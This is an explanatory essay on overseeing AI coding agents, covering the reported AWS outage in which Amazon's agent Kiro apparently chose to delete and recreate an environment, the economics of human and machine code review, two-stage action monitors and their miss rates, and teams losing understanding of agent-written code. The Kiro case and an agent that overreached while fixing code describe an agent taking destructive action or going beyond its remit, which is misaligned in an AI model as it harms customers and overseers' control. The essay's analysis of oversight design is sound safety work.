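In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at the company's cloud division, AWS, the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

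Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It writes that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

*Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. An AWS spokesperson also told The Stack that the engineer's role had wider permissions than expected, and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction matters little to anyone setting up an agent, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can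 do when it acts autonomously. Amazon's statement doesn't cover whether Kiro deleted the environment. After the incident, the company made peer review mandatory for production access.

The second set of events involves outages at Amazon's online shop. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2026), an internal document for a March meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

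By Amazon's account, the AI tool had no authority to act, so reducing its autonomy would have changed nothing. *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Briefly's summary of press reporting, says that some of the failures happened where a general rule requiring two people to authorise a change was absent or bypassed.

Reports also differ on what Amazon tightened. The Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes would need a senior engineer's sign-off, which Amazon denies (Rogelberg, 2026). NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews and had to document their changes before deploying to 335 critical systems. Amazon's denial and the NDTV report could both be true if the extra review applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI-written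 code caused the shop's outages, and the December case is a better example of an agent with too much access.

### Harms that a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a system doesn't undo the harm done while it was down. Amazon's customers didn't get their lost orders back when the site recovered. PocketOS's staff were rebuilding bookings from payment receipts and email logs until the company got its data back.

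Disclosure is worse because restoring a copy of the data doesn't make it secret again. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records from the developer's sessions they studied. The developer can cancel a leaked password but can't undo what somebody has already done with it. Nor can anyone undo what a recipient has already done with customer records that an agent sent to the wrong address.

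Other effects continue outside the company's systems. A bank can correct its credit rule, but an applicant it wrongly rejected may have lost the house they wanted to buy. Restoring last night's backup loses this morning's orders. If a shop emails 400,000 customers the wrong delivery date, it can only send a correction. A person should check that message before it goes out, even though the code that sends it takes only a minute to revert.

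## Budgeting reviewer attention and compute

Checking a mass email takes a few minutes and could stop 400,000 wrong messages, so it is clearly worth someone's time. Most reviews prevent much less harm on average, so a company has to decide which ones to pay for.

### A break-even rule

Human review pays for itself when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that a change contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss if the fault reaches customers, and C is the cost of the review.

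Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.5% of changes contain a serious fault, that a reviewer catches half of these, and that each missed fault costs $20,000. A review then saves $50 on average (0.005 × 0.5 × $20,000), so it is worth doing if it costs $40. If a machine reviewer first removes four fifths of the faults, the share of faulty changes falls to 0.1% and the same human review saves only $10. The $40 review would then be worth doing only if each missed fault cost more than $80,000.

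The second figure assumes that the person still catches half of the remaining faults. They will catch less than half if they tend to miss the same faults as the machine, and more than half if they have information that the machine lacks.

The rule can also be used to estimate the value of a risk score. The incident rates worked out earlier for Meta's trained model were 0.42% for the riskiest tenth of changes (the flagged ones) and 0.064% for the rest. If d and L stay the same, reviewing a flagged change is worth $42 and reviewing an unflagged one is worth $6.40. At $40 per review, reviewing every change loses money, while reviewing only the flagged tenth roughly breaks even.

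A company can estimate p from its incident records and d by planting faults. L is harder to estimate because a few disasters can dominate the average. If one fault in 1,000 costs $10 million, it adds $10,000 to the average loss. Fixed limits are safer than averages for losses that a company couldn't survive.

### How fast people can read code

The cost of a review depends mostly on how long it takes to read the change properly. Guides to code review still cite a study that finished in May 2006, when 50 developers at Cisco had reviewed every change to the company's MeetingPlace conferencing software for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results from 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines:

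- Reviewers found far fewer faults per line once a review covered more than 200 lines. The recommended maximum is 400.
- They should read no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, they probably aren't looking at the code.
- They should stop after 60 to 90 minutes, when concentration starts to drop.

At 400 lines an hour, a 200-line change takes half an hour, which costs $40 if a reviewer's time costs $80 an hour.

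These limits are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than their precision suggests. The study counted the faults that reviewers found but could not measure how many they missed. Large changes may contain fewer faults per line, for example because they move a lot of old code, and reviewers would then find fewer per line even if they read just as carefully. Smart Bear sold the review software that Cisco used and also did the analysis, and mikeconley.ca's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* cites this as a reason to be wary of the study. The average review covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few enormous changes could have raised the average considerably.

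In about 15% of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the author had added notes for the reviewer before the review, and reviewers found hardly any faults in those changes. After reading 300 of these reviews, Smart Bear concluded that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes, rather than that the notes had made reviewers less careful. An agent can easily write such notes for every change, but it is uncertain whether it would also find its own mistakes that way, and the notes could still lead the reviewer to miss a fault.

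Agents quickly produce more code than reviewers can read at these speeds. Ferris and Bonilla report that one developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), by Lyu, Williams and colleagues, went from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading that much at 400 lines an hour takes 25 to 50 hours, so each developer working at that pace would need at least one other person to do little except read.

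### What reviewers report

LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and two thirds said changes had grown larger. Since their organisations adopted AI, review had slowed down for 38% and sped up for 25%.

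Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, according to 82% of respondents. But 58% said reviewers understand the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Manual review in these organisations therefore often falls short of reading every line.

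CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from a shortage of human reviewers. The answers are also opinions, and respondents may blame review for delays that have other causes. Still, they had little reason to exaggerate how poorly they understand code they approve.

The survey also found that 68% of respondents say reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Sorting changes by risk could help their organisations more than hiring reviewers.

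*A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% as they saw more AI-written changes. They also left 22% fewer comments on the code, and the time a change spent waiting more than tripled. Better code could explain the approvals and the comments, but not the longer wait. Buenahora doesn't name the study and works for a company that sells tools to engineering teams.

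### Why saved review time can come back as repair time

The Claude Code team tries to minimise the human time each change takes. According to Wang, it tracks human approvals per change, human comments and how long a change waits for a person. For approvals, it uses both the median and the 95th percentile, which only one change in 20 exceeds. The median alone could look good even if a few changes each took up several people's time.

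All three measures also improve if people stop reading the changes. The team therefore tracks its revert and incident rates as a check, because time saved on review is no gain if engineers spend it fixing bad code.

Suppose a team stops reviewing 100 changes a week and saves half an hour on each, or 50 hours. If 4% of those changes contain a fault and reviewers used to catch half of those faults, two more faults now reach production each week. If each one takes ten hours to diagnose and repair, the team still saves 30 hours. At 25 hours each, the team saves no time, and customers are exposed to the faults. Repairs may well take longer without review, because the engineer on duty will be working on code that nobody has read.

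A guardrail based on rates doesn't capture the extra incidents that come from merging more changes, so a company should also record the hours it spends on repairs. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations track token use (tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for), but only 22% said they track faults that reach production, and 24% said they track no review measures.

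Machine review can create new repair work. The AI company Imbue (2026) gave comments from Claude's code review to another agent to fix the code. Some of the fixes broke working code, often because the agent changed more than the comment called for. Imbue found that long comments of over 6,000 characters gave the agent more scope to overreach than summaries of under 1,000. Tests therefore have to run again after every fix, including fixes for trivial comments.

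### What an agent review costs

Anthropic launched its code-review service in March 2026. On average, a review cost $15 to $25 and took about 20 minutes. Large changes cost more, and trivial ones get a lighter review. The service has since left preview, so the price may have changed. Anthropic also offers a cheaper, less thorough review tool that companies can run themselves.

With the invented numbers from the break-even rule, a $20 machine review that removes four fifths of the faults prevents an average loss of $80, four times its cost. For an unflagged change with a 0.064% chance of an incident, it prevents a loss of only about $10, half its cost. Low-risk changes should therefore get a cheaper machine review as well as less human attention. At 30,000 changes a day, Anthropic's peak, a $20 review of each change would cost $600,000 a day at list prices.

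A company can also pay for the same change several times. Anthropic lets customers run a review once, on request, or every time the author uploads new edits. With the last option, five uploads at $20 a review cost $100. Customers can set a monthly spending cap, but in the preview version the service skipped reviews once spending reached the cap, and a review that failed or timed out didn't block the merge. Merging without the review is reasonable when a person reads the change anyway, but in a tier where the machine is the only reviewer, a missing review has to block the merge. Otherwise, code will merge unreviewed once the budget runs out.

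Developers who run a Claude Code review on their own machine can set its effort from low to max. At low effort, it reports only its highest-confidence findings. Osmani warns that the tool keeps the last setting, so a developer who chose low effort for a spelling correction will also get a low-effort review of a payment change unless they reset it. A company can avoid this by setting the effort automatically based on the risk tier.

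Machine review takes up human time too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give OpenAI's formula for the value of a review comment:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

A comment's expected value is the chance that it is right multiplied by what the company saves if it is, minus the cost of having a person check it and the expected damage from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves $50, checking costs $10 and a false alarm costs another $15, a comment that is right 80% of the time is worth $27, while one that is right 20% of the time loses $12.

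OpenAI therefore accepts that its reviewer will miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. This is a good choice for a reviewer that assists people, but it is less suitable for one that approves code itself, because no one reads the code afterwards and each miss matters more. A company that lets its review assistant approve code should adjust it to flag more possible faults and measure its miss rate again.

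Someone also has to maintain the machine reviewers. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test for its machine reviewer and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. In the healthcare case that Ferris and Bonilla studied, each additional reviewing agent gave the operator more to supervise, because she had to know what it had looked at before she could rely on its verdict.

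### Two-stage checking

A company can save tokens by running a cheap check on every action and an expensive one only on those the cheap check flags as suspicious. The average cost per action is c₁ + f × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and f is the share of actions flagged. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 cent and the expensive one 20 cents. If the cheap check flags 8.5% of actions, as the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode did with harmless actions in Anthropic's tests, the average cost is 2.7 cents, compared with 20 cents for running only the expensive check on every action.

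In a two-stage review, the second stage checks only what the first one flags, so the first should flag too much and the second should clear the false alarms. The second stage can also clear real dangers by mistake, which is why auto mode's miss rate rose when Anthropic added a second stage.

In Anthropic's code review, several agents read the whole change, looking for different kinds of fault, and a verification step then tests each suspected fault against how the code behaves. Every change gets at least one full reading, but detailed checking is limited to the suspicious parts. This is one reason the price depends on how many suspected faults need verification.

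### Does more computation improve a review?

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation OpenAI's code reviewer needs. They took faults that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, then ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same code with different token budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious faults. Larger budgets mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

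This makes sense, because writing a correct change can involve a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only one counterexample. But as the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. A company that sets its review budget by testing on old human-written changes could therefore set it too low for its agents' work.

The test could count only known faults. It would have missed any new ones that a larger budget helped the reviewer find, so it probably understates the benefit of extra computation. GPT-5.1-Codex is also a year old, and newer models may need different budgets.

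Repeated reviews are another way to use tokens, but their benefits are less reliable. One Claude Code change went through 50 or more rounds of review overnight. At Anthropic's average price and running time, that many rounds would have cost at least $1,000 and taken almost 17 hours, so these must have been shorter than average and were probably cheaper. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that predated the change.

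Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a smaller case in which the reviewing agents all saw the same security problem but still disagreed about how to fix it after three rounds and about half an hour. The company recommends stopping when agents disagree this way, because more rounds won't settle a question that depends on what the business wants.

The break-even rule applies to each round separately. With a 0.5% chance of a $20,000 fault, the expected loss is $100. If every round removes half of the remaining faults, the first cuts the expected loss by $50, the second by $25 and the third by $12.50, so at $20 a round the company should stop after two. However, finding a serious fault suggests that the change is worse than average. paddo had a change in which every round found more bugs in the refund code, many of them real. If rounds are still finding serious faults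 when a change reaches a cap, such as the Claude Code team's three rounds, the change should go to a person.

Many review rounds are only about style. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only important faults after its first pass, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round.

### Does tiered oversight keep most of the speed?

Kang estimates that tiered oversight would let a bank keep 84% to 97% of the speed that its agents would have with no oversight. The central estimate comes from assuming that 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed in tier 3, 20% at 85% in tier 2 and 10% at 55% in tier 1:

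0.7 × 98 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 55 = 91.1

The arithmetic is right, but every input is an assumption, as Kang acknowledges. No bank has measured either the shares or the speeds.

The method of averaging also makes the result look better than it should. If the shares are numbers of tasks, and the tasks are of equal size and run one after another, the company has to add up the time they take. A task at 55% speed takes 1.82 times as long (1 ÷ 0.55), so the central case becomes

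1 ÷ (0.7/0.98 + 0.2/0.85 + 0.1/0.55) ≈ 88.4%

| Kang's case | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | Kang's result | Result from adding up times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 60% of tasks at 95% speed | 25% at 80% | 15% at 45% | 83.8% | 78.3% |
| Moderate | 70% at 98% | 20% at 85% | 10% at 55% | 91.1% | 88.4% |
| Optimistic | 80% at 100% | 15% at 90% | 5% at 65% | 96.8% | 95.8% |

Tasks in the strict tier may also be longer to begin with. Kang gives three fictional examples that take about 8 minutes in tier 3, 45 minutes in tier 2 and four hours in tier 1. If all tasks took those times and ran at the central speeds, the bank would keep only about 68% of its speed, because the few tier 1 tasks would account for most of the time. That figure also rests on invented numbers, but it shows how much the result depends on the numbers chosen.

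A larger omission is that the speeds don't change with the amount of work. In the central case, 30% of tasks need a person. A bank with 200 tasks a day would need at least 60 human approvals, or 30 hours of reading at half an hour each. If its agents then produced 1,000 tasks a day, it would need 150 hours of reading a day, and without more reviewers the queue would grow until the speeds in the table no longer applied. Agents can work on other tasks while one waits, so the delay matters less at low volumes. Kang's general conclusion is still plausible, since reviewing 30% of tasks takes less time than reviewing all of them. To know how much speed it would keep, a bank has to measure its own waiting times.

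### Losing the understanding of the code

If a company stops reviewing a kind of change because each review prevents only $10 worth of faults, its engineers also learn less about the code, and that loss doesn't appear in any budget. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls the result cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and according to InfoQ, the Anthropic team behind it says that nobody has a complete mental model of the product and that nobody needs one. An engineer who needs to understand some part can ask Claude to explain it. A good argument for this view is that large programs outgrew any one person's memory long before AI. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* agrees that developers have always worked with incomplete knowledge, but argues that people who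 write code, even messy code, build at least a partial understanding of it, which people who accept generated code may not do.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web page for a game similar to noughts and crosses. The experiment compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

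The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot's users but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding features, mainly because they started with a more complete page, but did worse once the analysis adjusted for that head start. Students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Most students still preferred to use an agent because it was quick and easy.

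The participants were students working on a small program with GPT-4.1, an old model. Some questions tested whether they remembered which functions were in their code, which a working engineer can look up. The agent's users did not do clearly worse on one type of question, about how the page would behave if a piece of the code changed, and that may be the most useful kind of understanding for a reviewer. The results on the extra features are better evidence, because a company needs people who can change its code when an agent is unavailable or keeps getting the change wrong.

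*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closer to testing review itself. Its 35 participants, who included professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both. Participants found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task did worst. The difference is modest, and each program was only a single method, but the results suggest that engineers review code they requested from an AI somewhat less well than code they wrote themselves.

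The wider evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 52 developers in which those who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library scored lower on a later quiz. They also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference. None of these experiments followed a team for months on a large system, where the effect could be much larger or could disappear as people learn to ask better questions.

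Lyu and colleagues found that some developers handed bugs back to agents because people could no longer follow the code, and relied on tests to check the repair. This works as long as the agent can find the fault and the tests can detect it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) warns that lost understanding can go unnoticed while tests pass and features ship, and that a plausible explanation from an AI doesn't necessarily give a person lasting understanding. The explanation may also be wrong, and claudenews (2026) asks in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* how anyone would notice the error if Claude both writes the code and explains it.

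Anthropic is probably right that nobody needs to understand all of a large program, but each part may still need someone who understands it. Someone at the online shop has to know enough about the receipt code to recognise a wrong explanation, and to turn the feature off if the agent can't repair it.

A company can add the value of the reviewer's knowledge, U, to the break-even rule, so that a review pays when p × d × L + U > C. After machine review, the $40 human review prevents only $10 of loss, so it is worth paying for if U is more than $30. Nobody has a good estimate of U, but it is probably high for the first few changes a person reads in an important system and close to zero for the hundredth deletion of dead code.

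The company can keep its knowledge of the code without having people read every change. Each engineer can regularly read a few changes in the systems they are responsible for and explain why the code works as it does. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* similarly recommends using code review to check understanding, which works only if reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind a change. A harder test is to put a known fault in a copy of the system and see whether an engineer can find and fix it without an agent. If nobody on the team can, that system should stay in a stricter tier until somebody has learned it.
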